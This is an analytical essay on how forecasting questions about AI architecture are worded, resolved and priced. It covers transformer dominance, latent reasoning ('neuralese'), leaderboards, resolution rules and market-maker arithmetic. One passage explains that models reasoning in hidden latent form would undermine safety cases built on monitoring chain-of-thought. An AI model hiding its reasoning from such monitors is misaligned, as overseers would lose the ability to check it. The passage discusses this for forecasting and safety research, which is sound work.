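Companies disclose especially little about how their models are designed. According to the project website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero for information about the model itself, including its size, components and architecture. These companies do tell customers basic facts, such as whether a model accepts images, so a zero probably means incomplete disclosure rather than none. Anthropic scored above zero, but a company can do that without publishing its model's architecture.

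The index covered models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). OpenAI published a system card for Astra, a much newer model, but still hasn't confirmed the report that Astra runs part of its network in a loop.

With open weights the problem mostly disappears. Software that runs Kimi K3 assembles the network from a configuration file, and a wrong entry would stop the model from working properly. According to SemiAnalysis's InferenceX page on the model, the file gives the type of attention in every layer, so anyone can check it in a few minutes. The totals match those in Moonshot's technical report, which erogol summarizes in a newsletter.

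A model's configuration file can also contain details that the announcement leaves unclear. Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* describes how Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, tracks word order. In the layers that attend to the whole text, a learned position term covers 1,024 tokens, and tokens further back get none. Raschka says this is easy to miss in the release post but visible in the configuration. Barnett's definition of "transformer-like" requires positional encoding, so a resolver would need the file to apply it to Inkling. But the file doesn't record how the company trained the model, so it can't settle questions about training method or the source of a capability.

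A question-writer could therefore ask only about open models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* already catalogues their layers, with entries up to November 2026, so resolving the question would take little work. But closed models may change first. If the report about Astra is right, a leading closed model has started to loop while Kimi K3 has not, and a question about the best open model would have missed the change.

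### Leaderboards

A leaderboard can show which model is best, but someone still has to determine that model's architecture. Eterevsky's Manifold question would resolve as soon as a non-transformer took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "retired, dead", and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it as archived.

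Eterevsky had planned to use "another similar ranking" if Hugging Face disappeared or fell into obscurity, but only the leaderboard closed. A sensible resolver would use another ranking anyway, but the choice could change the answer. Burtenshaw's first recommendation was Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. The old leaderboard ran fixed tests on open models, so a model could easily lead one ranking and not the other.

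The old leaderboard also had serious errors. In February 2025 Hugging Face re-scored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected some correct mathematical answers over their formatting. tairc reports in *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* that some models moved more than 200 places. A question that resolves as soon as a model reaches first place could resolve because of an error like this.

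The model ranked on a leaderboard may also differ from the published one. In April 2025 Chatbot Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). A resolver who looks up the winner's design in its public files is assuming that those files describe the model that won.

Careful wording can prevent some of these problems. Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?* uses Chatbot Arena rankings to decide whether a diffusion language model has taken the top spot. It specifies which tab and setting to read, counts a tie for first place as a yes, and uses earlier published rankings if the site is down on the last day.

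A forecasting question that relies on a leaderboard will miss an important model that never appears there, however the question is worded. In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, FutureSearch forecasts when six new AI companies will first have a frontier model. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, deliberately releases nothing, and another, AMI Labs, is building world models, which a ranking of text models can't measure. If AMI is right, FutureSearch expects the first sign to come from a source that none of FutureSearch's questions cover. Leaderboards may therefore be worst at detecting the companies that are trying hardest to move away from language models.

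### The creator or another judge

On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually resolves it. Barnett will choose the best model of 2027 by his "sole judgement", using benchmarks, personal experience and the range of tasks each can do. Biddulph will look mainly at difficult reasoning tests and then use "best judgement". A human judge can handle developments that the rules don't cover, which is an advantage in questions that run for years.

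Question creators often make rulings casually. Biddulph took "a quick glance" at the paper, according to the reply on Manifold, before deciding that recurrent-depth models would probably count. Biddulph and Eterevsky both promise not to bet on their own questions. This removes an obvious motive to cheat but doesn't help them learn what is inside a closed model.

Traders can also read the same rules very differently before a ruling. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a new design that is generally on par with leading transformer-based models. An automated trader bought Yes and put its chance at 75%, because it thought Mamba-3, a state-space design published in March 2026, met every condition. Another trader bought No and told it to check the criteria again. The market stood at 28% in May 2026. The second trader seems right, since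 Mamba-3 did well on standard benchmarks at a small scale and the rules require much more.

Johnson would probably defer to Scott Alexander on what counts as neuralese, but Alexander never agreed to be the judge. He might not write about neuralese, or might use the word differently from the traders. Getting a judge's agreement before the question opens is safer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. The two bettors needed an arbiter near the deadline because they had never settled what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant.

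### Labels and leaks

Another option is to accept the developer's own description of its model. Accrue's question counts a model as a diffusion model if the developer's official documents clearly identify diffusion as central to how it generates text. This is easy to check, and a company is unlikely to lie in a technical paper about something its own engineers could expose. But a start-up looking for investors gains from calling a modest change "post-transformer", and an established company may prefer to hide a large one from competitors.

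Leaks can provide evidence that companies won't disclose. Schulz counts a model that a company is known to use internally for real work, even if nobody outside can buy it. Outsiders would often learn of such a model only from a leak. FutureSearch's question about Safe Superintelligence similarly relies on reporting and independent expert assessment.

Leaks about architecture tend to be incomplete. The Information's report on Astra, for example, leaves open whether the number of loops is fixed, which could matter under Schulz's definition. A question that accepts leaks should specify how many independent reports are needed and what happens if the company denies them. It also shouldn't rely on a single source that one person could alter. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket question about a Ukrainian town, to be resolved using maps from the Institute for the Study of War.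 Hours before the deadline, someone changed the map to show a Russian capture that hadn't happened. Polymarket resolved the question Yes, and the institute later said the change was unapproved.

### Panels

*AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) proposes a "resolution council" for questions that have no other source of resolution. Its members would give their best estimate of, for example, the amount of computation in the largest training run so far. Metaculus has such councils, which can consist of one person, but reserves them for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site.

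*Question writing on Metaculus* says that the site rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. Staff could easily read K3's configuration file in that time, but investigating Astra would take far longer.

The real-money sites use other kinds of judge. At Kalshi, an employee decides whether the rules have been met. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote. Voters will usually expect each other to choose the true answer, but if the question turns on how to classify a hybrid model, they might expect each other to choose whatever label the newspapers use.

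A panel of engineers would be better at classifying an unusual design, but if the design were secret, the panel would know no more than anyone else. Sempere makes a similar point about a question on extinction risk, where a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A panel could learn more by asking companies narrow questions in confidence and publishing only the classification. OpenAI publicly compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, so a company might agree to answer "Does the model reuse any layers before producing a token?" If it refused, the panel could at least report the refusal.

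### What loose wording costs

The best-known dispute over fine print was about whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had worn a suit. He had vowed not to wear one until the war ended, and according to Astral Codex Ten, Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether he would wear one by various dates. When he wore a formal jacket to the Pope's funeral, most news organizations declined to call it a suit, and the voters ruled No.

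Over the following months Zelensky wore other borderline outfits, and journalists began using the word "suit". The voters were supposed to follow both the media and their own earlier ruling, which now conflicted. They changed sides several times before settling on No. A menswear writer told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't consider it a suit.

Everyone could see what Zelensky was wearing, so the traders were betting on how other people would use a word. The same could happen with a hybrid model. Suppose traders are certain that one will lead in 2027 but think its creator is as likely as not to call it a transformer. The price will be 50%, and a researcher might conclude that the field's technical future is uncertain when traders are unsure only about how the question will be resolved.

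### Defaults when the evidence runs out

A default rule determines how a question resolves when the evidence is unclear or missing. Suppose forecasters think there is a 30% chance that the leading model will no longer be a transformer by some date. They expect the public to learn the model's design half the time if it has changed and 80% of the time if it hasn't. If the rule counts a secret design as a transformer, they should forecast a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the question resolves as a switch. If the rule counts a secret design as a switch, they should forecast 44% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), even though their beliefs about the technology are the same.

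Gao's market resolves Yes, in the transformer's favor, if it is too close to call which architecture is best. Gao reasons that a tie means nothing has clearly surpassed the transformer. This rule makes sense for a question about a completed paradigm shift, but it makes the market less useful as a warning, because an alignment researcher would want to know as soon as a new design matched the transformer.

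Robincvgr's default on Manifold is to accept the developer's own description, which favors commercially useful labels and old brand names. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", so someone could argue that OpenAI markets every GPT model as a transformer, regardless of its actual architecture. The default also can't settle the question if the developer says nothing.

Some rules favor the transformer even when the design is public. Under the rules of a Manifold question on whether transformers will lose their dominant position by the end of 2027, hybrids with transformer components don't count as a loss. Nemotron 3 Super would therefore count as a success for the transformer, even though it does most of its mixing with Mamba-2.

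The Manifold question about opaque reasoning in open models relied on traders to supply the evidence. It would resolve No at the end of 2025 unless someone posted evidence from two benchmarks in the comments. The creator promised to try to investigate any claim within a week. This was a practical way to share the work, and traders holding Yes had a reason to search. But in a small market the reward may be too small to justify the effort, and nobody can tell whether a No resolution means that the event didn't happen or that nobody looked for evidence.

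Barnett avoids a default by waiting until information about the architecture comes out. This protects the accuracy of the final answer, but a question about 2027 could still be open in 2032, when the answer would be useless for planning research.

### Ambiguous and annulled questions

Metaculus has two ways to end a question without an answer. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict or the available material doesn't cover the point. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't determine how to resolve it, or when one of the question's assumptions turns out to be false. A secret architecture would normally lead to an Ambiguous resolution, and a published hybrid that the definition doesn't clearly include or exclude could lead to annulment. Metaculus doesn't score forecasters in either case.

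Under the policy, staff try to avoid both by following the written criteria wherever a reasonable reading allows. The policy compares these criteria to a legal contract. If a source goes out of date, the staff will look for an equivalent unless the question forbids it. Even so, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that many Metaculus questions end ambiguously after moderators have reviewed them.

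A forecaster gets no score if the question ends without an answer, so a rational forecaster should give the probability of a Yes *assuming that there is an answer*. In the example above, the public learns of a switch 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5) and learns that there was no switch 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). Her forecast should be 0.15/(0.15 + 0.56), or about 21%, although she believes that the chance of a switch is 30%. A reader who doesn't know this will overestimate her confidence in the transformer.

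The distortion is much worse if a question can't resolve No. Suppose the question is whether any leading company has ever used latent reasoning in secret. Only a Yes could be proved, for example by a leak. If Metaculus annulled the question when no leak appeared, a forecaster could enter 99% without risk, because she would be scored only if she was right. Metaculus warns in its policy about questions like this, where the only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment.

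The possibility of annulment also reduces the expected reward for careful research. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of annulment sees the same chance that her work will earn nothing. On Manifold, the equivalent is an N/A resolution, which cancels the trades and returns people's money. Losing traders therefore have a reason to argue that the question was unclear. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one trader argues that a demand for N/A is a strong sign that the creator should refuse.

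That trader thinks people should ask for clarification before they bet. Another points out that someone who notices the rules favor Yes can profit by buying quietly, but if she asks the creator to confirm it, other traders may see the reply first and take the profit. Ambiguities can therefore stay hidden because the people who understand them best gain by keeping quiet.

A companion question can estimate how likely another question is to resolve ambiguously. In May 2022, Metaculus (2022) opened one about its question on Russian troops in Kyiv. The 28 forecasters put the chance of an ambiguous resolution at 50%, and the companion question resolved Yes. A similar companion for an architecture question would show how much of the uncertainty was about whether companies would disclose their designs. To correct the 21% forecast fully, a researcher would also need to know how much more likely companies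 are to reveal an old design than a new one.

### Questions that have come due

Several questions about transformers and latent reasoning have passed their resolution dates. Their rules and the public evidence indicate how they should have resolved, but this inference is weaker than a confirmed result.

The Metaculus question about December 2025 and Gao's market should both have resolved Yes. According to Manifold, Gao's market stood at 97% on 14 December 2025 and was due to close on 2 January. The benchmark survey that Dubach reports supports both answers. For closed models, such a survey has to rely on what companies have said and on the lack of reports to the contrary. A Yes was very probably correct, but the evidence for it would have looked the same if one company had secretly switched.

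Biddulph's first market on latent reasoning, Manifold's *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?*, stood at 18% in April 2025 and was due to resolve in January 2026. It almost certainly should have resolved No. Biddulph's later market uses the same definition, and all its remaining dates resolve Yes as soon as the best model qualifies. In April 2026 people were still trading its first date, 1 January 2027, at 39%, so Biddulph evidently didn't think the best model had qualified.

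Schulz's earliest dates were 1 January and 1 July 2026. In December 2025, Manifold traders put the chance that at least one leading model would use neuralese at 5% for January and 22% for July. The public evidence favored No for January. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* says that no neuralese model works at scale despite significant effort, and *What is neuralese?* says that no publicly available model is known to use it.

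The answer for July was probably also No, but narrowly. On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which meets a literal reading of Schulz's definition, and OpenAI released Astra in September. Because Schulz also counts models in internal use, the answer could change if it emerged that OpenAI's staff were using Astra for real work in June. The rules don't specify whether evidence that appears after the date can reverse a resolution. Metaculus, by contrast, sometimes corrects a resolution that was wrong on the information available at the time.

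Schulz also asked when *all* the leading models would use neuralese. Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* gave this 5% for January and 17% for July. One leading model with a published, conventional design is enough to prove that not all of them use neuralese, even if every other design is secret, but proving that none of them does would require knowing how every leading model works.

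The Manifold version of the Frankle–Rush wager and the first date in Biddulph's later market come next, both on 1 January 2027, and Metaculus has scheduled its question about language benchmarks for the following day. Biddulph may have the hardest decision, because if Astra is the best model on the reasoning tests, the answer depends on whether an unconfirmed report in The Information is good enough evidence, and the rules don't mention leaks.

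## Reading the forecast when few people trade

The two main forecasting sites have disagreed by more than 30 percentage points about whether transformers will still lead on 1 January 2027. In August 2025, the price on Manifold's version of the Frankle–Rush wager was 56%, with 126 traders, while Metaculus forecasters gave nearly the same event 92%. The Metaculus forecast reached 98% in November 2025, with about 20 forecasters, and the Manifold price was 64% in April 2026, with 129 traders.

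### Explaining a gap of 36 points

Timing can't explain the gap in August, because both figures come from the same month, and it makes the later gap harder to explain. By April 2026 the transformer had to last only eight more months, so Manifold's price should have been the higher of the two. Lindy's Law, which uses only the transformer's age, gives 88% for November 2025 and 93% for April 2026.

Definitions probably explain part of it. A trader who expects a hybrid to lead must also guess whether the two bettors would accept it as "Transformer-like". If she gives a hybrid a 40% chance of leading and thinks there is a 50% chance they would reject it, her price falls by 20 points. Metaculus forecasters face the same problem but can worry about it less, because the site might well annul a question whose wording didn't cover hybrids.

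Neglect probably explains much of the rest. Between August and April, Manifold's market gained three traders and about Ṁ2,000 in trades. (Mana, written Ṁ, is Manifold's play money, and Manifold's *FAQ* values Ṁ100 at a dollar.) The market's 129 traders include people who have since sold all their shares. Some activity had nothing to do with transformers. Early on, one trader announced "strong principled reasons" for holding the price at 50% for a day, apparently so that a subsidy could phase in.

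The Metaculus forecast isn't very reliable either. In October 2024 it was 72%, with 13 forecasters, and four months later it was 90%, with 16. In August 2025 Barnett's older question about December 2025 stood at 90%, with 65 forecasters, while the question about January 2027 stood at 92%. Together these forecasts implied that the transformer was more likely to lead in January 2027 than in December 2025. The later date still had the higher forecast in November. The likelier reason is that different people answered the two questions, though the wording also differs slightly and a design can lose the lead and regain it.

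A reader in April 2026 would have done best to start from about 90% and treat Manifold's 64% mostly as a sign of doubt about the ruling and low attention to the question.

### When "all" costs more than "at least one"

Schulz's Manifold markets accompany *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), which argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning could help show that a dangerously capable model is safe to use. Latent reasoning, or neuralese, would undermine that argument. In one market, traders bet on when at least one leading reasoning model will use neuralese, and in another they bet on when all of them will. If all of them use it by a given date, at least one does, so the price of "all" should never be higher than the price of "at least one" for the same date.

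At the end of October 2025, the forecast for "all" was higher than the forecast for "at least one" for four of the nine dates. For January 2028, "all" stood at 59% on Manifold with one trader, and "at least one" stood at 52% with three. The table shows the dates from 2027 onwards.

| Neuralese by | "All", 30 Oct 2025 | "At least one", 31 Oct 2025 | "All", 15 Dec 2025 | "At least one", 14 Dec 2025 |
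|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Jan 2027 | 34% | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| 1 Jul 2027 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 Jan 2028 | 59% | 52% | 55% | 54% |
| 1 Jul 2028 | 66% | 54% | 59% | 57% |
| 1 Jan 2029 | 66% | 66% | 62% | 66% |
| 1 Jul 2029 | 76% | 76% | 66% | 76% |
| 1 Jan 2030 | 83% | 83% | 69% | 87% |

By mid-December, a second person on Manifold had traded on "all" and seven had traded on "at least one", and the contradictions had shrunk to one or two points.

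In October a trader could have bought NO on "all" for 41 and YES on "at least one" for 52. That costs 93 and pays at least 100 whether all, some or none of the leading models use neuralese. But the guaranteed profit is 7.5% over 26 months, or about 3.4% a year, and it shrinks as she buys, because her purchases raise both prices. The contradiction could last because traders had little to gain by correcting it.

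If no leading system were a reasoning model, "all leading reasoning models use neuralese" would be logically true and "at least one does" would be false. In February 2026, two traders on Manifold put the chance of there being no leading reasoning models in January 2028 at 34%, in another market from the same paper. A chance that large would make the October prices consistent, but few resolvers would settle "all" as Yes because there were no reasoning models left.

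The equal prices for 2029 and 2030 are also strange because they imply no chance that some leading models will use neuralese while others don't, which is what we would most naturally expect during any transition.

### How an automated market maker sets a price

A market on Manifold can run with only one human trader because an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, takes the other side of each trade and then adjusts the price. The best-known rule for adjusting the price comes from Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007).

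Hanson started from a way of scoring a single forecaster, who earns more the higher the probability she gave to what actually happened. In the market version, anyone can replace the current probability *p* with a new one, *q*, and receives the difference between the two scores. If the event happens, she gains *b* ln(*q*/*p*). If it doesn't, she loses

*b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

She pays this possible loss in advance, so it is the cost of moving the price. The number *b* sets the market's depth, which is how much it costs to move the price. With *b* = 100, raising the price from 50% to 64% costs 100 × ln(0.50/0.36), or about 33 units, and earns a profit of 25 if the event happens. Raising it from 64% to 98% costs 289 units for a possible profit of 43. A trader with only 30 units can't raise the price from 50% to more than 63%, however certain she is.

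The trader's expected profit is *b* × *D*(belief, price), where *D* is the same divergence that McCaslin and colleagues used to score questions. If she thinks the probability is 98% and the price is 64%, she expects to make about 36 units on the 289 she stakes.

The sponsor of the market covers the traders' winnings. If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, or 69 units when *b* is 100, no matter how many people trade. Hanson designed the rule to work with one participant or many, and a lone forecaster has good reason to move the price to her real belief. But the price then reflects only her opinion, and it may stop short of her belief if she can't afford to move it further.

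Manifold uses a different rule, called Maniswap, for yes-or-no markets, according to a user's post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (October 2025). The market maker holds a pool of *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares and keeps *yʷn*¹⁻ʷ constant, where *w* is an adjustable weight. The price is *wn*/(*wn* + (1 − *w*)*y*). In markets with several answers, such as Schulz's, Manifold fixes the weight at one half, so the product *y* × *n* stays constant and the price is *n*/(*n* + *y*).

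Suppose the pool for one date holds 25 YES and 25 NO shares, and a trader bets Ṁ5 on YES. Her Ṁ5 becomes five YES and five NO shares, which bring the pool to 30 of each. She then takes out YES shares until the product of the two counts is back at 25 × 25 = 625, leaving 20.8 YES shares in the pool. She ends up with 9.2 YES shares, and the price is 30/50.8, or 59%.

A pool of that size fits the records well. On 26 October 2025, Schulz's Manifold market on linguistic drift had one trader and Ṁ20 in trades. Seven dates still stood at 50%, one had fallen to 34% and one had risen to 66%. Two bets of Ṁ10 would produce those changes in pools of 25 and 25. Against the same pool, bets of Ṁ5, Ṁ10, Ṁ20 and Ṁ30 produce prices of 59%, 66%, 76% and 83%, which are the October prices of "all" for January 2028 and later. The 59% therefore very probably came from somebody betting Ṁ5, the equivalent of five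 cents.

When few people trade in a market, the price alone can't show whether it moved because traders learned something or because one person spent a little mana, Manifold's play money. The forecasts for every date in Manifold's linguistic-drift market moved within four days, by which time a second person had traded. Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer fell from 51% on 1 February 2026 to 44% on 23 February.

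In April 2026, six traders put the chance of a shift at 15% on Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, which had Ṁ100 of liquidity (the size of the pool). If its pool works as in the example, a bet of Ṁ33 would have raised that to 36%, which was the chance against the transformer in the wager market on the same day. The wager market has Ṁ3,600 of liquidity, so the rise in the transformer's chance there from 56% to 64% would have taken about Ṁ740 in bets, or $7.

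Forecasts with few participants can also agree by accident. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first public model with neuralese recurrence was 19 June 2027, from 13 forecasters. In December, Schulz's "at least one" market was at 50% for 1 July 2027. This close match may not be independent confirmation, because Schulz's dates apparently opened at 50%, and the "all" market was also at 50% for that date in both October and December.

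### Why distant questions drift towards 50%

A market's price can be misleading even with many careful traders if the payoff is years away. Suppose a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere and is 98% sure that a YES share will pay a dollar in four years. The share is worth 0.98/1.05⁴ to her, or about 81 cents, so she won't buy it for more than that. A NO share is worth only 1.6 cents, so she won't bet against the event unless YES costs more than 98.4 cents. If every trader were in her position, the price could stay anywhere between 81 and 98.4 cents.

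This dead zone helps explain a bias found in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013), which covers more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money site. Prices were fairly accurate for events in the near future. For distant events, prices were too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes another reason that prices lean towards the middle, drawn from work by Werner Antweiler. When a YES share costs about 20 cents, a two-cent error offers a return of 11.1% to someone buying YES but only 2.5% to someone buying NO, who has to tie up 80 cents. Buyers of YES are therefore more willing to wait, which pushes low prices up. At high prices, buyers of NO have the higher return, which pushes prices down.

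Newer studies find the same pattern on current sites. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds it over long horizons in every subject it examined on Kalshi and Polymarket. By its estimate, even one week before a political question resolves, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Applying the same correction to the wager market would raise 64% to about 75%, though nobody has shown that it works for questions about AI.

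Discounting seems to cause much of the bias. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimated how much traders discount a payoff for each length of wait and adjusted prices accordingly. The adjustment removed roughly 48% to 88% of the extra error that came with longer waits, depending on how the discount was estimated. It improved overall accuracy only modestly, because most of the uncertainty about a distant event would remain without discounting.

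An interest rate of 5% can't explain the wager market, because eight months of it takes only about three points off a price of 98%. But good traders on Manifold can earn far more than 5% by betting on other questions. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one user with about Ṁ121,000 reported making around Ṁ4,000 a month, which compounds to nearly 48% a year. At that rate, a claim that is 98% likely to pay in January 2027 was worth about 75 cents in April 2026, and one on an event four years away would be worth 21 cents.

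Manifold lends traders mana against their bets, which offsets some of this cost. But the same user had reached the borrowing limit and complained of "staring at 5%+ returns on 3-year market, and no way to invest". A skilled trader who sees a mistaken forecast on a question that runs to 2030 may therefore have good reason not to correct it.

Metaculus forecasters don't tie up any money, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them. Their weakness over long horizons is that they wait years for feedback and may never return to update their forecasts.

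### How much a bigger crowd helps

A small crowd on Metaculus does surprisingly well on questions that resolve within a year. In *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Dillon (2021) scored the forecasts on 626 resolved questions a quarter of the way through each question's life. He used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

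Questions with 8 to 11 forecasters had an average score of 0.196 (lower is better), those with 23 to 31 averaged 0.174, and those with 91 to 127 averaged 0.133. Each doubling of the crowd was associated with an improvement of about 0.012, but the 95% confidence interval included no improvement. Popular questions may also be easier, so Dillon followed 163 questions as their crowds grew. The average score was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of that gain came from news that arrived in the meantime. He concluded that he would trust ten forecasters nearly as much as thirty.

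By that standard, the January 2027 question has enough forecasters, with 20, but Schulz's markets have too few traders, with one to seven. But Dillon excluded questions lasting more than a year because he had earlier found Metaculus poorly calibrated on them, and nearly all questions about AI architecture last longer than that.

Even large crowds find AI hard to forecast. Metaculus analyzed its own record and found a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI. That is better than guessing, but only as good as the score of a forecaster who always gives the likelier answer a 71% chance and is right 71% of the time.

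An August 2026 analysis, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, compared market prices with a simple rule of predicting the overall rate of Yes in each group of markets. Three days after opening, prices in year-long markets were barely more accurate than that rule. AI markets improved greatly as they approached resolution. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the first Ṁ1,000 in trades. These results are provisional because the author had filtered out markets using information unavailable at the time of the forecast, and planned to withdraw the post after a reader pointed this out. Still, they suggest giving very little weight to an early price on a question about 2030.

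Real money doesn't guarantee better forecasts. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found that Kalshi prices were fairly accurate, especially near closing, but buyers of cheap shares lost money on average, which means unlikely events are overpriced there too. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that in Kalshi's political markets, prices in trades of more than 100 shares lean further towards 50% than prices in single-share trades. Hanson cites play-money markets that forecast film revenues and scientific progress well. Real money mainly attracts effort to questions where there is plenty to win, and as Astral Codex Ten complains, the big sites now concentrate on sports instead of slow questions that are hard to resolve.

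### Subsidies and interest

A sponsor can make a neglected question worth researching by deepening the market. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats Hanson's *b* as the sponsor's price for information, so an important question should have a larger *b*. Suppose a market opens at 50%, and a forecaster who spends a day on the question comes to believe 90%. She expects to earn 0.37*b* by trading. For that to cover a day's work at $400, *b* must be about $1,090, and the sponsor can lose at most about $750. Several years of misdirected research would cost far more. But if her research leaves her at 50%, she earns nothing, even though that finding would also help the sponsor.

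On Manifold, part of a subsidy can be lost if it is added late to a market with several answers. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* gives the example of adding Ṁ1,000 to a three-answer market priced at 80%, 10% and 10%. The pool's value rises by only Ṁ377, and the rest is lost because the fixed weight can't accommodate it. A sponsor of a market like Schulz's should add the money at the start, while every date stands at 50%, or use separate yes-or-no markets. A large subsidy added later can also make a bad price harder to correct, because traders then need more mana to move it.

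Paying interest on open bets compensates traders for tying up their money until a question resolves. Kalshi has paid it since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, which is too recent to show results on questions lasting several years. Maresca therefore simulated markets with language models as traders. When the event was two years away instead of four days, prices were less accurate, and traders put 17% of their wealth into the market instead of 75%. Interest raised that share to 62% and restored about 83% of the lost accuracy.

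The bias from waiting was 0.72 percentage points in the simulation, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points Page and Clemen found in real markets. The problem may be smaller than people thought, or the simulation may have understated it because its traders were unusually rational or never lost interest and left.

Manifold's own attempt to pay interest failed within days. On 7 January 2026, a user commenting on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) said that if Manifold paid interest, he would open a long-term market called "resolves YES" and keep almost his entire balance in it. Manifold did pay 5% a year, but withdrew it partly because people were creating fake markets to collect it. The post argues that interest wouldn't have been enough anyway, because it matches what a trader could earn safely, not what a good trader earns by betting. Another commenter thought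 the real obstacle was the lack of feedback, and wondered whether Manifold would still exist in 2029.

### Panels and linked questions

Members of a paid panel can receive a fee when they answer, instead of waiting for the question to resolve. The fee also gets people to work on dull questions. If Dillon's results carry over, ten capable people would provide most of the benefit of a much larger crowd. The panel should forecast again every few months, since a single round can't reveal a trend. Paying only for participation gives people little reason to be accurate, so part of the fee should depend on their accuracy on questions that resolve soon.

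Contradictions like the one between "all" and "at least one" need a different remedy. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed markets that cover every combination of answers at once. For Schulz's pair, traders would bet on three outcomes: no leading model uses neuralese, some but not all do, or all do. If the prices were 45%, 20% and 35%, "all" would be 35% and "at least one" would be 20% + 35% = 55%. No trade could push "all" above "at least one", because the price of "at least one" includes the price of "all".

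Such a market can cost the sponsor less than two separate ones. If its three outcomes start out equally likely, the sponsor can lose up to *b* ln 3, or 1.10*b*, compared with 1.39*b* for two markets that start at 50%. But the number of combinations grows very quickly as questions are added, and Hanson warned that keeping the prices up to date becomes computationally intractable in the worst case.

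Readers can run a simpler check themselves by seeing whether the probabilities rise with the date, and at a believable rate, since a model that has appeared by 2028 has also appeared by 2029. In November 2025, Manifold's market on when a non-transformer would become the top open model gave 20% for the end of 2025, 60% for the end of 2026 and 63% for the end of 2027. These prices imply a 50% chance during 2026 if it hadn't happened before then, but only a 7.5% chance during 2027 if it still hadn't happened. Nothing about the technology suggests such a drop, so the prices for later dates were probably stale. Fixing a contradiction doesn't make a forecast accurate, though. Setting both of Schulz's October prices for January 2028 to 55% would make them consistent, but they would still rest on the opinions of about four people.

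### AI forecasters

AI systems can now supply a careful forecast for almost any question, including ones that no human would bother with. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models could be about as good as an average user of a forecasting site but were worse than top human forecasters.

By mid-2026 the gap between the best human forecasters and the best AI systems had almost closed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes systems that have a leading model do long research with specialised tools. In one seasonal Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions, humans came first and second and a system from the company Preseen came third. Preseen's system fell to about 40th the following season, but only two of the ten leading humans stayed in the top ten, so one tournament shows little about who is best. Scott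 Alexander judged the best humans and the best systems too close to rank, and the trend in Metaculus's data pointed to parity around the start of 2027.

The low price of AI forecasts makes a large difference for neglected questions. Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute forecast from FutureSearch's system, which cited 212 sources. He says a team of human superforecasters might need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 a question, a research group could update fifty questions every month for $4,800 a year. It could also ask an AI to ignore the fine print and forecast the event the group cares about. A market can't do this because it pays traders according to the written rules.

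Most questions in the tournaments are about elections, wars and prices, and resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten expresses less confidence about long-term and unusual events, and a change in how AI works is both. AI specialists have previously beaten superforecasters at predicting AI progress. Systems can also misread technical criteria, as the automated trader on Manifold did with Mamba-3.

Nobody seems to have measured how often these systems make the same mistakes. When Alexander asked about halving the rate of colds by 2040, FutureSearch's system answered 7%, Preseen's answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. On a US-China treaty to slow AI, the two systems gave 1% and 2.2%. The answers could be close because both systems forecast well, or because similar underlying models read the same web pages, possibly including the Manifold price that the forecast was supposed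 to check.

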